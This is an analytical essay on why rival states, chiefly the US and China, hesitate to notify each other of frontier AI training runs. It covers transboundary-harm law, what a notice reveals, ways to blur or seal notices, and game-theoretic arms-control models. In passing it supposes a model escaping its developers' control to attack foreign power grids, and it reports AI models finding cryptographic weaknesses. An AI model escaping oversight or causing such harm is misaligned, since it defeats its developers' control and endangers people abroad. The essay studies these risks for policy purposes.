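# Why Rival States Are Reluctant to Notify Each Other of Frontier AI Work

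## Notification between states and the US-China contest in AI

In international relations, notification is a message from one government to another about an activity or event in its territory that could affect the other. Governments notify each other of reactor accidents, and some nuclear rivals notify each other of missile launches. They have no settled practice for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. The United States and China build the most advanced of these models, and each regards the technology as central to their rivalry.

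Suppose a government learns that a laboratory on its soil will start training a model next month that is much stronger than any in public use. Its advisers expect that the model could find and exploit weaknesses in the software that runs power grids, and they are not sure the laboratory could keep it under control. An accident might well reach the country's main rival. If the government warned the rival, the rival would have time to protect its grid. But it would also learn that a jump in capability was coming, and roughly when, while there was still time to hurry its own programme or try to steal the result. Saying nothing is also risky. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that leaders with no information about the other side's testing or guardrails "will understandably assume the worst", which is that the other side has given up on safety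 in order to win.

The activity in this example is a training run, the continuous computation, often lasting months, that produces or substantially improves a model. Engineers measure its size in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the training compute of a model is the total number of them. The capacity of the machines is a different quantity, which analysts often state in H100-equivalents: one unit is the computing capacity of a single H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Time connects the two. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and a large run might get 40% of that in practice. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), would then perform

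100,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Anyone who knows the number of chips and the dates can therefore estimate the size of the run.

### Three kinds of notice

A government could give notice of frontier AI work before it starts, at regular intervals during it, or after something has gone wrong. Its reasons for holding back differ a good deal among these three cases.

Prior notification comes before an activity begins, such as a training run or the deployment of a finished model. It is the most useful notice to receive and the most harmful to give, because it tells a rival about a capability that does not exist yet and that the rival could not have observed for itself. Notice before deployment is somewhat less harmful if the model will go on sale, since the public will soon see it anyway. But a laboratory or an army may keep its best model for its own use.

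A routine declaration of facilities is closer to an inventory. A state lists its large data centres, say once a year, with their locations and perhaps their capacity in H100-equivalents, but doesn't report what runs on them. Such a list goes out of date slowly and reveals little about any one model. Much of it would be hard to hide anyway, because the buildings are very large and use a great deal of power. Governments worry instead that saboteurs could use the list of addresses as easily as inspectors could.

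Incident notification follows an event such as an AI system attacking computers abroad. By then the rival may already feel the effects, so the notice reveals less. It can also serve the sender, since a government whose runaway software is damaging foreign networks urgently needs to explain that it did not order an attack. Companies in both countries already face reporting rules at home. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, cites California's SB 53, which requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", including loss of control and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). New York's RAISE Act sets a window of about 72 hours, and Chinese frameworks require rapid reporting of serious incidents. A government that already collects such reports can more easily share some of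 them, and in 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Some reluctance remains because an honest account of an accident is embarrassing and may expose a weakness that an enemy can use.

Under-notification means failing to give notice that was due, or giving notice that is late or incomplete or that understates the activity. A government can do this without making a false statement, for example by reporting a run a month after it starts, or by reporting a run's planned size without later reporting that the laboratory doubled it. A state that never accepted a duty to notify may be secretive, but it does not under-notify, so it matters whether any rule creates such a duty.

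### What international law asks

The nearest thing to a general rule on notification is the *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a body of jurists that drafts international law for the United Nations. The 19 articles concern lawful activities that risk significant harm in another country, whether a low probability of disaster or a high probability of lesser but still significant harm. The "State of origin", where the activity takes place, must first assess the risk. If it finds a risk of significant harm, Article 8 requires it to give the "State likely to be affected" a "timely notification of the risk and the assessment", together with "the available technical and all other relevant information on which the assessment is based". It must then wait up to six months for a reply before authorising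 the activity. If consultations fail, the State of origin may still go ahead, provided that it takes the other state's interests into account.

The Commission explained each article in a commentary, *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). Article 8 applies to projects planned by private entities as well as by states, which matters for AI because companies do most of the training. The Commission cited the Corfu Channel case of 1949 as a precedent. In that case, the International Court of Justice held that Albania should have warned British warships of a minefield in its waters, basing this duty on "elementary considerations of humanity".

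Article 14 lets a state withhold information "vital to the national security of the State of origin" or "to the protection ...", as well as information "concerning intellectual property". The state must still "cooperate in good faith with the State likely to be affected" and provide "as much information as possible under the circumstances". The International Law Commission called the provision a "narrow exception" and said that a state still owes, for example, a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm. But domestic law normally determines what counts as an industrial secret, and the Commission acknowledged that the article relies on the parties' good faith.

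Between rivals in AI, this narrow exception could cover most of the information that the rule requires states to share. A company would class a model's design, training data and test results as industrial secrets, and a defence ministry could call much of the rest vital to national security. Even the general description of the risk is harder to give than for a chemical plant. A state can warn that a plant might leak chlorine without revealing how the plant makes its product. But a model's danger lies in what it can do, so a state can't describe the danger without revealing the capability to some degree.

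The articles give states less room to withhold notice of accidents. Article 17 requires the State of origin to notify the other state of an emergency "without delay and by the most expeditious means", and the Commission took "without delay" to mean immediately upon learning of it. In its commentary, the Commission tied the secrecy exception to Article 8, Article 12 (exchange of information while the activity goes on) and Article 13 (information to the public), but not to the emergency notice in Article 17.

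Under Article 11, a state that has received no notice may request it if it has reasonable grounds to believe that an activity endangers it. It must document those grounds; the Commission wanted more than "a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". The State of origin must then notify or give documented reasons for refusing. If those reasons do not satisfy the other state, the two must consult, and the State of origin may have to suspend the activity for a time during the consultations. The Commission added that failing to notify is not necessarily a breach, because the State of origin may have assessed the activity and concluded in good faith that it posed no risk abroad. That defence would be easy to make for AI, because even the developers cannot be sure before a training run what the finished model will be able to do.

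It is doubtful that the articles apply to AI. They cover only harm through "physical consequences", and the Commission required that the harm arise from the activity itself and not from a later policy decision. It gave the example of a weapons stockpile, where the articles cover the risk of an accidental explosion but not the risk that the owner goes to war. By that test, a government that fears its rival will use a model as a weapon has no right to be notified. A model that escapes its developers and shuts down a foreign power grid is a closer case, since nobody decided to cause the harm. However, the damage would travel through software, and the Commission's illustrations involved reservoirs, smelters and chemical pollution. The Commission also declined to list the covered activities, partly because new technology would soon make the list outdated, and left states free to specify activities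 in their own agreements. The United States and China could specify large training runs in such an agreement, but they have not.

No treaty applies the duty to AI, and the articles are not a treaty. According to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Sixth Committee* (2022), the Assembly's legal committee again proposed commending the articles to governments and returning to the subject at the 82nd session, which opens in 2027. Members disagreed in the debate, which the United Nations summarised in *Sixth Committee Speakers Remain Undecided about Best Use of Draft Texts*. Egypt wanted a binding convention, while New Zealand, speaking also for Australia and Canada, saw "little to be gained" from one.

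Neither the United States nor China has pressed for more. *U.S. Remarks at a Meeting of the Sixth Committee* (Bigge, 2022) describes the articles as "non-binding standards to guide the conduct and practice of states". China's *Statement by Mr. Yang Xi* (Yang, 2019) calls them a valuable reference but advises against a convention for the moment. The United States has since hardened its tone. *UN General Assembly adopts resolution confirming state obligations to combat climate change* (JURIST, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the American diplomat Tammy Bruce rejected as "unfounded" the International Court of Justice's view that states have a legal duty to prevent global transboundary harm. The dispute was about climate change, but a government that rejects the duty there is unlikely to accept it voluntarily for AI.

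Some lawyers still think that a duty exists. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives one from the human right to life. It argues that a state is responsible if it fails to address a threat to life that arises on its territory and strikes abroad, and that AI development can pose such a threat. A more cautious article in Just Security, an American forum on law and security, finds that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow companies to develop AI agents on their territory. Neither argument extends to prior notification, since a state could take great care over a training run without telling anyone.

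### The distance between the two countries

What a state stands to lose by notifying a rival depends partly on how close the two are. In December 2026 the leading closed models, which their developers offer only as a service, are American. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

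Other measurements put the gap between open and closed models higher. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison over 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose data outsiders cannot see. The smaller estimates call for caution because developers can tune a model to public tests, knowingly or not. A larger uncertainty is that all these figures describe publicly available models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Each government can therefore judge the public gap to within some months, but the actual gap much less well. Prior notice of a training run would help it estimate the actual gap.

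Gaps of this size are also a problem for the waiting period in Article 8. If an American laboratory delayed a run for six months while Beijing considered its reply, a Chinese competitor three months behind would have twice the time it needed to catch up, unless it also had to wait.

Mutual suspicion makes notification between the US and China harder. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a study for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, Camp and Bachman (2025) put competition first among the obstacles to working together. Each side thinks the other competes unfairly. Americans accuse Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) lists that autumn's American moves against the practice: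 steps by three US security agencies, new complaints from Anthropic and OpenAI's first public report on its countermeasures. Moonshot had earlier attributed the strength of its previous model, Kimi K3, to an original architecture. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 even after the American companies had tightened their defences. This is evidence against the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on copying, but it doesn't rule out some copying.

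China's main grievance is the American export controls on advanced chips, which leave its researchers with far less computing power. Sheehan warns against loosening the controls in exchange for Chinese promises on safety, and says the United States should walk away from talks if that is all Chinese officials want. The chip controls and suspicions of copying both make notification harder. A laboratory that suspects its rivals of copying its work will not want its government to announce when its next model will be ready, and a country under chip controls is reluctant to disclose how many chips it has.

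## What a notice tells a rival and how it can tell less

Almost any useful notice of a training run would include a chip count and a completion date. Governments have not agreed on a form for such notices, so the entries below are invented for a run of the size calculated earlier.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Laboratory A, a private company |
| Site | One data centre, with its address |
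| Chips | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Start | 1 March 2027 |
| End | 30 May 2027 |
| Expected abilities | Finds and exploits flaws in common software without human help |
| Test results (added after the run) | 70% on an agreed test of hacking skill |

### Reading the notice field by field

A rival learns little from the developer's name if everybody already watches the company. It learns a lot if the name is unfamiliar or the developer is a defence ministry, because it may not have known about the programme. In both cases, its intelligence service can see whose engineers to approach and whose networks to enter over the next few months. American laboratories look like feasible targets. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers.

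A rival probably knows of most of the other country's large data centres already, but not which one is hosting this run. With the address, it can point its satellites at that site for three months and look for recruits among the technicians there. The dates also help, because a thief gains most by copying the weights near the end of the run, when they are almost complete.

A rival can use the chip count to estimate the country's minimum total stock. A country using 100,000 H100-equivalents on one run has at least that many, and probably more, because a company needs other chips for experiments and for serving its customers. Notices of three overlapping runs of this size would raise the minimum to 300,000. For China this may be the most sensitive field, because American officials would use the figure to judge how well the export controls work, and might tighten them if it were high. However,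 100,000 H100-equivalents could be a smaller number of newer chips or a larger number of weaker ones, so the figure alone would not show whether a Chinese laboratory was using Nvidia chips or domestic ones. An analyst who can estimate the site's power use could narrow that down, since less efficient chips need more electricity for the same work.

A rival can act on the dates in a notice. Laboratory A will finish its run on 30 May and will then need weeks or months for tuning and tests. Suppose the rival learns this on 1 March and can free 150,000 H100-equivalents from other work. It could do the same computation in 60 days, so even after three weeks of preparation it would finish its run nine days before Laboratory A. It would also need the data and the methods, and a hurried run can fail, but without the notice it would have had no particular reason to start.

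A rival that knows the chips and dates can estimate the size of the run, about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the earlier calculation. It has to guess only the utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that the engineers achieve in practice, which that calculation put at 40%. At 30% the run would be 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and at 50% it would be 3.9 × 10²⁶. Keeping the utilisation secret therefore hides very little, since the rival's estimate is off by about a quarter in either direction.

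Leaving out one field doesn't help much either. If the notice gave the total compute and the dates but no chip count, the rival could divide the compute by the length of the run and work out that the sender was using 100,000 chips. The sender has to leave out two fields, such as the chip count and the exact dates. "About 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP during the coming year" fits both 100,000 chips working for 90 days and 25,000 chips working for 360 days.

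### Adding a test result

The entry on expected abilities is only a forecast. Although it is alarming to read, it mainly shows what the developers are aiming for. A test result is more useful because the rival can combine it with the amount of compute to estimate algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation.

Suppose the rival has plotted the scores of its own models against the compute that went into them, and its curve reaches 70% on the agreed test at 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Laboratory A got there with 3 × 10²⁶, so its methods are three times as efficient. The rival can turn this ratio into time. If its own methods become g times more efficient each year, its lag in years is

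lag = log 3 / log g.

With g = 3 the rival is a year behind in methods, and with g = 9 it is six months behind. Because utilisation is uncertain, the efficiency ratio could be anything from 2.3 to 3.9, which with g = 3 means a lag of 9 to 15 months.

Laboratory A may also have tuned its model to the test, which would make its methods look better than they are. It may have used a lot of computation outside the notified run, for example to generate training data, in which case the model took more computation than the notice suggests. Even a rough ratio is useful to the rival, though. A ratio of three suggests that somebody at Laboratory A knows a method worth stealing. If the ratio were below one, the rival's leaders would learn that their own laboratories are more efficient.

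### What a rival can learn without a notice

Some of this information is available to anyone once a model is on sale. A foreign engineer who can get an account, directly or through an intermediary, can measure the model's scores and speed and see its price. An open-weight model reveals more, because anyone who downloads it can count its parameters (the individual numbers among the weights). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters used for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens (fragments of text). The downloaded file shows how many parameters are used for each token, but not how many tokens the model was trained on. Since the best Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed, Washington can learn more from released Chinese models than Beijing can from American ones.

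For closed models, outsiders have neither number. They must guess the compute from indirect signs, such as the size of the developer's known data centres, and their guess may be far off without their knowing it.

An analyst who overestimates a model's training compute underestimates its developer's efficiency by the same factor. If analysts estimated 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a model that took 0.9 × 10²⁶, they would credit the developer with less than a third of its actual efficiency. Even months of testing the finished model would not expose the mistake, because its scores don't show how much compute was used to train it. The analysts would need the company's own figures, which a notice might supply.

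Such a correction would be useful to a competitor. Performing 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 26 days on the 100,000 H100-equivalents in the specimen notice, or 87 days on 30,000. A country under chip controls would learn that it could produce such a model with a much smaller data centre than its analysts had assumed, if its engineers found equally good methods.

A rival also can't test a model that its developer has not released. The company may be using it internally to write code or do research for its successor, or the government may be holding it back. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking and electronic spying agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. A foreign analyst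 who judged American AI by the products on sale would miss these models and would also misjudge when American models were finished, because a model may be finished long before its release.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

That autumn, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how much to reveal about weaknesses that their unreleased models had found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said that researchers at each company had separately found such weaknesses while testing the models "in recent months" (Anthropic, 2026). They said that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and had consulted it about what to disclose and when.

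The statement gives no date for that first report, but press accounts narrow it down. According to VandeHei, the companies had been talking privately with the government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. These talks may have begun before anyone found the particular weaknesses, so the summer is only the earliest likely date. The latest likely date comes from a Reuters report, carried in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. One source said that Anthropic had been holding off such research since October and that Google's had nearly stopped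 in November, both at the NSA's request. The NSA therefore knew enough to ask for a halt at least a month before it warned the public on 2 December.

Britain is the only foreign government that these accounts say was briefed. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of its National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Whitehouse, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the NSA as the source, but neither gives a date for the briefing. So Britain knew by 3 December, and possibly much earlier. Germany's cybersecurity agency recommended a fast change of encryption that month, according to *BSI empfiehlt zügigen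 Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026), but it didn't need a secret briefing to do so, because the NSA had just given the same advice in public.

None of these accounts mentions a warning to China, which may have learned of the matter from an NSA press release. A weakness in the mathematics is the same in every country, so any Chinese bank or ministry that uses the affected algorithms is exposed too. But a warning detailed enough to help Chinese defenders would also have helped Chinese codebreakers, and VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials feared China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to break encryption. This is an example of the transparency-security trade-off, in which information that reassures or protects another state can also expose one's own.

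The public disclosure was about as thin as the companies and the government could make it. They did not name the algorithms, and the companies withheld their methods and what they called their "exact discovery timelines". A foreign codebreaker could still infer a good deal:

- The weaknesses exist. Whitehouse called the discovery both "new" and "valid", and a mathematician who knows that a search will succeed has much more reason to begin it.
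- They lie outside the post-quantum standards, the newer American encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. That leaves the older algorithms to search.
- The companies see some urgency, since they brought forward the change of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.
- An AI model can find such weaknesses, and two companies' models did so separately.

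The last inference also counts against secrecy. If two laboratories found weaknesses independently within a few months, a third could too, and the companies wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". If a Chinese laboratory already has the same result, withholding the details would keep them from defenders but not from the people most likely to misuse them. Neither Washington nor the companies can easily find out whether one does, because that laboratory would have the same reasons to keep quiet.

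Withholding details also caused confusion. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of warnings that even cybersecurity experts struggled to interpret. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published an unrelated theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption. On Wednesday the NSA called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, while a separate statement by the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, written the day before the companies' statement, reported that those who knew the details had apparently promised secrecy, leaving other specialists to work from fragments. A rival government that received such a vague notice would have the same difficulty and would be quicker to suspect that the sender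 was hiding something worse.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks that its researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic published the post even though it also showed competitors what the model could do. The company disclosed less in December more because of the danger to users than because it wanted to hide a capability.

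Companies may soon have less say in such decisions. According to Reuters, the NSA is considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant finding in AI-backed codebreaking. It is also considering security clearances for people who do sensitive work of this kind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Under such a rule, any notice to a rival would have to get past the agency first.

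### Blurring, delaying and sharing a notice

A government can make a notice less revealing by giving ranges instead of exact figures. Suppose Laboratory A's notice gave 50,000 to 150,000 H100-equivalents and a duration of 60 to 120 days. Each range is fairly narrow, but the uncertainties multiply, so the compute could be between 1.0 and 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A rival that needs 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the same score would calculate an efficiency ratio between 1.4 and 8.7. It would know that it was behind, but at g = 3 it could not tell whether the lag was four months or two years.

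The same method can be used to give only a site's general location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes ways to confirm a chip's location remotely, for instance by timing signals between the chip and servers in known places. Such a check could show roughly where a chip is without revealing its exact location. But it depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the result.

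Ranges leave room for under-notification. A laboratory that doubled its run from 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would stay within a band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, so its government would owe no correction. If the lowest band ended at 10²⁶, a laboratory could also stop just short of that limit. Narrower bands would catch more of these changes but reveal more to the rival.

States could also delay the notice. If the rule called for notice 180 days after the end of a run, the rival would hear of Laboratory A's run on 26 November 2027. By then the model might have been on sale for months, and the rival could no longer use the date to get ahead. The date would also come too late to help the rival protect its power grid, so a delayed notice would not work as a warning. The chip count and the address would still be current, because data centres stay in use after a training run ends. The rival could also compare the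 notice with its own analysts' earlier estimates and correct their methods for the next run.

In a simultaneous exchange, neither side can read the other's notice first and then trim its own. This deals with the fear of being the only one to disclose, but the country with the better methods still gives away more, even if both fill in the same form. A country with no run to report reveals that by submitting a blank form. Either side can also still lie. The two governments could limit the loss by exchanging one field at a time and stopping if the other side's entries looked implausible.

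A trusted third party could hold the full notices and answer only agreed questions, such as whether either country has a run above 10²⁷ FLOP in progress. The number of questions would need a strict limit, because ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can place a figure in one of 1,024 intervals, which is more precise than most notices would be. Washington and Beijing would also probably struggle to agree on an institution to hold the files, and any institution that did would become a prime target for espionage. The NSA, by contrast, could pass its findings to Britain because the United States and Britain are allies with classified channels between them.

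A machine might do some of this work. Scher and Thiergart discuss trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that would run only code both sides had approved and would show neither side the other's data. A government could put a model in one and let a rival test it, and the rival would see only the score. They also suggest a data centre both countries trust, where a verifier could repeat part of a declared training run to check the record. But they warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, and most of the mechanisms in their survey still needed years of research and development. A rival that knew the compute could also estimate efficiency from the score.

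### Sealing a record with a hash

A government willing to reveal the facts later but not yet can use a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the contents of a record before the government discloses them. The method relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single digit produces a very different one. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its string or to find two files with the same string.

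Laboratory A's government would proceed as follows:

1. Before 1 March it writes the record m, with the developer, site, chips and planned dates. It also picks a long random number r, called the salt.
2. It computes h = H(r, m), where H is the hash function, and publishes h. It keeps r and m secret.
3. At an agreed time, or when a dispute arises, it gives r and m to the rival.
4. The rival computes H(r, m) for itself and compares the result with the published h.

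The salt matters because a notice contains so little that a rival could guess it. If there were 20 plausible developers, 50 sites, 200 round chip counts, 365 start dates and 180 durations, there would be about 13 billion possible records. Without a salt, a computer that tried a billion a second would find the one that matches h within about 13 seconds. With a random 256-bit salt, it would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ salts, or about 10⁷⁷, for every possible record, which no computer can do.

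If the strings match at the opening, the rival knows that the record hasn't changed since h appeared. After an accident, a government accused of secretly planning a much larger run could open the record to show that it had written down 100,000 chips before the run began and hadn't changed the figure afterwards.

The government could also hash each field separately, with its own salt, and then publish a hash of the list of hashes. It could later reveal the start date while keeping the chip count secret. Commitments also improve a simultaneous exchange. If both sides publish their hashes before revealing their records, neither can rewrite its notice after reading the other's. But the side that reveals second can still read the other's record and then refuse to reveal its own.

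If a government published a new hash just before each run, a rival could count and date the runs even while the records stayed sealed. Governments could avoid this by publishing one hash on the first day of every month and sealing a blank record when they had nothing to report.

The method depends on a secure hash function, and AI models are now finding weaknesses in cryptography. A government that secretly learned how to produce two records with the same hash could commit to that hash and later reveal whichever record suited it. The December findings are mildly reassuring because Anthropic and OpenAI said that the post-quantum standards were unaffected, and one of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, is built entirely from hash functions. But a commitment requires that nobody can find any two records with the same hash, which is a stronger condition than the one SLH-DSA mainly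 relies on.

A commitment only protects a record from later changes, even if the hash function is perfect. A government can seal a false record as easily as a true one, and the strings will still match when the record is opened. It can also seal an honest and an understated version of the same run and later choose which to open, unless the rules allow only one numbered record per site each month and require the government to open every record.

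Leaving a run out is easier still. Suppose Laboratory A makes five runs in a year and its government seals records of only four. All four open correctly, and nothing in the four strings reveals the fifth run. The rival can't tell this case from one in which the laboratory made only four runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checking declared computing from ruling out undeclared computing. For the second task, a verifier must account for the use of every known data centre and establish that there are no hidden ones.

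## Why transparency can cost a state its security

Wars and arms races are expensive for everyone in them, so rivals should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. They often fail, and *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, attributes this partly to secrecy. Fearon imagines two people who can either agree on how to split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. The fight is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each feels certain of winning, each values the fight at $100 − $20 = $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

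The two states could clear up the disagreement by sharing what they know about their own strength, but Fearon argues that each has reasons to hide or lie about it. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or deter a challenger. It may also hide its strength when revealing it would let an enemy prepare. The enemy knows that states do both, so it discounts what it hears. If saying "we will fight" were enough to make a rival demand less, every state would say it, including those that would give in, and the rival would learn nothing.

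Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan and saw little need to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff thought his country had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had good intelligence on the Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not just tell the Russians this, because they would not have believed it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

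A government with a strong AI programme may likewise be tempted to overstate a model's capabilities to look further ahead than it is, or to understate them so that the other side doesn't speed up its own work, tighten its export controls or attack.

Even complete honesty does not always prevent a fight. To adapt Fearon's example, suppose the players receive the $100 next year, either can reopen the split until then, and one player's chance of winning a fight will meanwhile fall from 50% to 10%. Fighting today is worth $30 to that player. Next year it would be worth 0.1 × $100 − $20 = −$10, so the player would then have to accept almost nothing. The other player would promise half the money to avoid a fight now, but cannot bind itself to keep the promise once it is stronger. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. The players agree about their relative strength, now and later, and the weakening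 player attacks because it knows it will be weaker next year.

### Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control

If states can't trust each other's words, they could let inspectors look. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why they so seldom do. Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. Each round goes as follows:

1. The watching state either takes costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own, or offers a peaceful settlement.
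2. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If it accepts, it can still invest in new arms secretly. The investment may fail, in which case it can try again in the next round.
4. The watching state may detect the investment. Its chances are better if the other state is open.

A deal to refrain from arming needs a minimum chance that cheating will be detected, or the state that could arm will cheat. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. The minimum is higher if new arms would arrive quickly or greatly shift the balance of power. Satellites and spies are sometimes enough to meet it, which allows a "closed" deal without inspectors. When they are not, the state that could arm must let inspectors in.

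There is also a maximum amount of openness that a state can safely allow. Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Beyond some level of access, the watching state would gain more by using what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The security requirement is that monitoring stay below that level. If detecting cheating takes more access than that, no level of monitoring will work, and both states will keep paying for arms they would rather give up.

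Coe and Vaynman prove that if transparency did not endanger the arming state's security, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The arming state could admit enough inspectors to guarantee that any cheating would be detected, and it would lose nothing by doing so.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two limits interact. Suppose a secret breach gains a state 10 if nobody notices and costs it 20 if the other side detects it. With a detection probability of d, cheating doesn't pay as long as

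(1 − d) × 10 − d × 20 ≤ 0, or d ≥ 1/3.

Let t be the level of transparency, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). Transparency reduces the watched state's security by 12t, and the deal is worth 3 to that state, so it will accept a t of at most 1/4. The deal requires detection of at least 1/3. If detection equals t, the deal is impossible because t would have to be at least 1/3. If better monitoring raises detection to 2t, a t of 1/6 is enough, and the watched state loses 2 in security for a net gain of 1.

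| Illustrative case | Transparency needed | Most the state will accept | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection equals t | 1/3 | 1/4 | No |
| Better monitoring: detection equals 2t | 1/6 | 1/4 | Yes |
| Safer inspections: security cost falls to 6t | 1/3 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Satellites alone catch one breach in five | 1/6 | 1/4 | Yes |
| Better monitoring, but a breach gains 100 | 5/12 | 1/4 | No |

The example simplifies Coe and Vaynman's model by treating exposure as simply a harm to the watched state. They derive the limit from the watcher's temptation to exploit that exposure. The last row matters most for AI. The more a secret lead is worth, the more certain detection has to be, so a government that expects AI to decide the rivalry will want more access than its rival can safely give.

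### The evidence from Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup. The office that hid the weapons programmes also handled his personal security, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. His fear was reasonable, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether a new request from the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was still hiding weapons.

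Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory for civil planes could soon turn out bombers, and only inspectors could have told which it was making. Britain refused inspections, partly because the Admiralty did not want anyone to know how low Britain's stocks of war material were. If France had found out, it might have stopped believing in the British guarantee it relied on against Germany.

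During the Cold War, talks on a freeze of nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks later succeeded because spy satellites could by then count silos. Satellites were not enough to verify a ban on mobile intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. It later proposed limiting access to one production site, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type and reveal nothing else about it. That approach led to the INF Treaty of 1987.

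These cases support the model well, though a government can also use security as an excuse. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their generals had resisted inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real military strength. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

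### Why AI is a hard case

Large data centres are slow to build, but the same chips inside them can train a shopping assistant or a system for attacking networks. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe therefore place AI in an arms control "dead zone" in their chapter of a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Checking how a country uses its AI would mean looking into both its military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on features, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognisable.

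Coe and Vaynman expect inspections of civilian sites to expose fewer state secrets, which should make it safer to inspect privately owned AI companies. But the secret that matters to the state may be the company's product, and an inspector who learns enough to evaluate a model has often learned something about how to build one.

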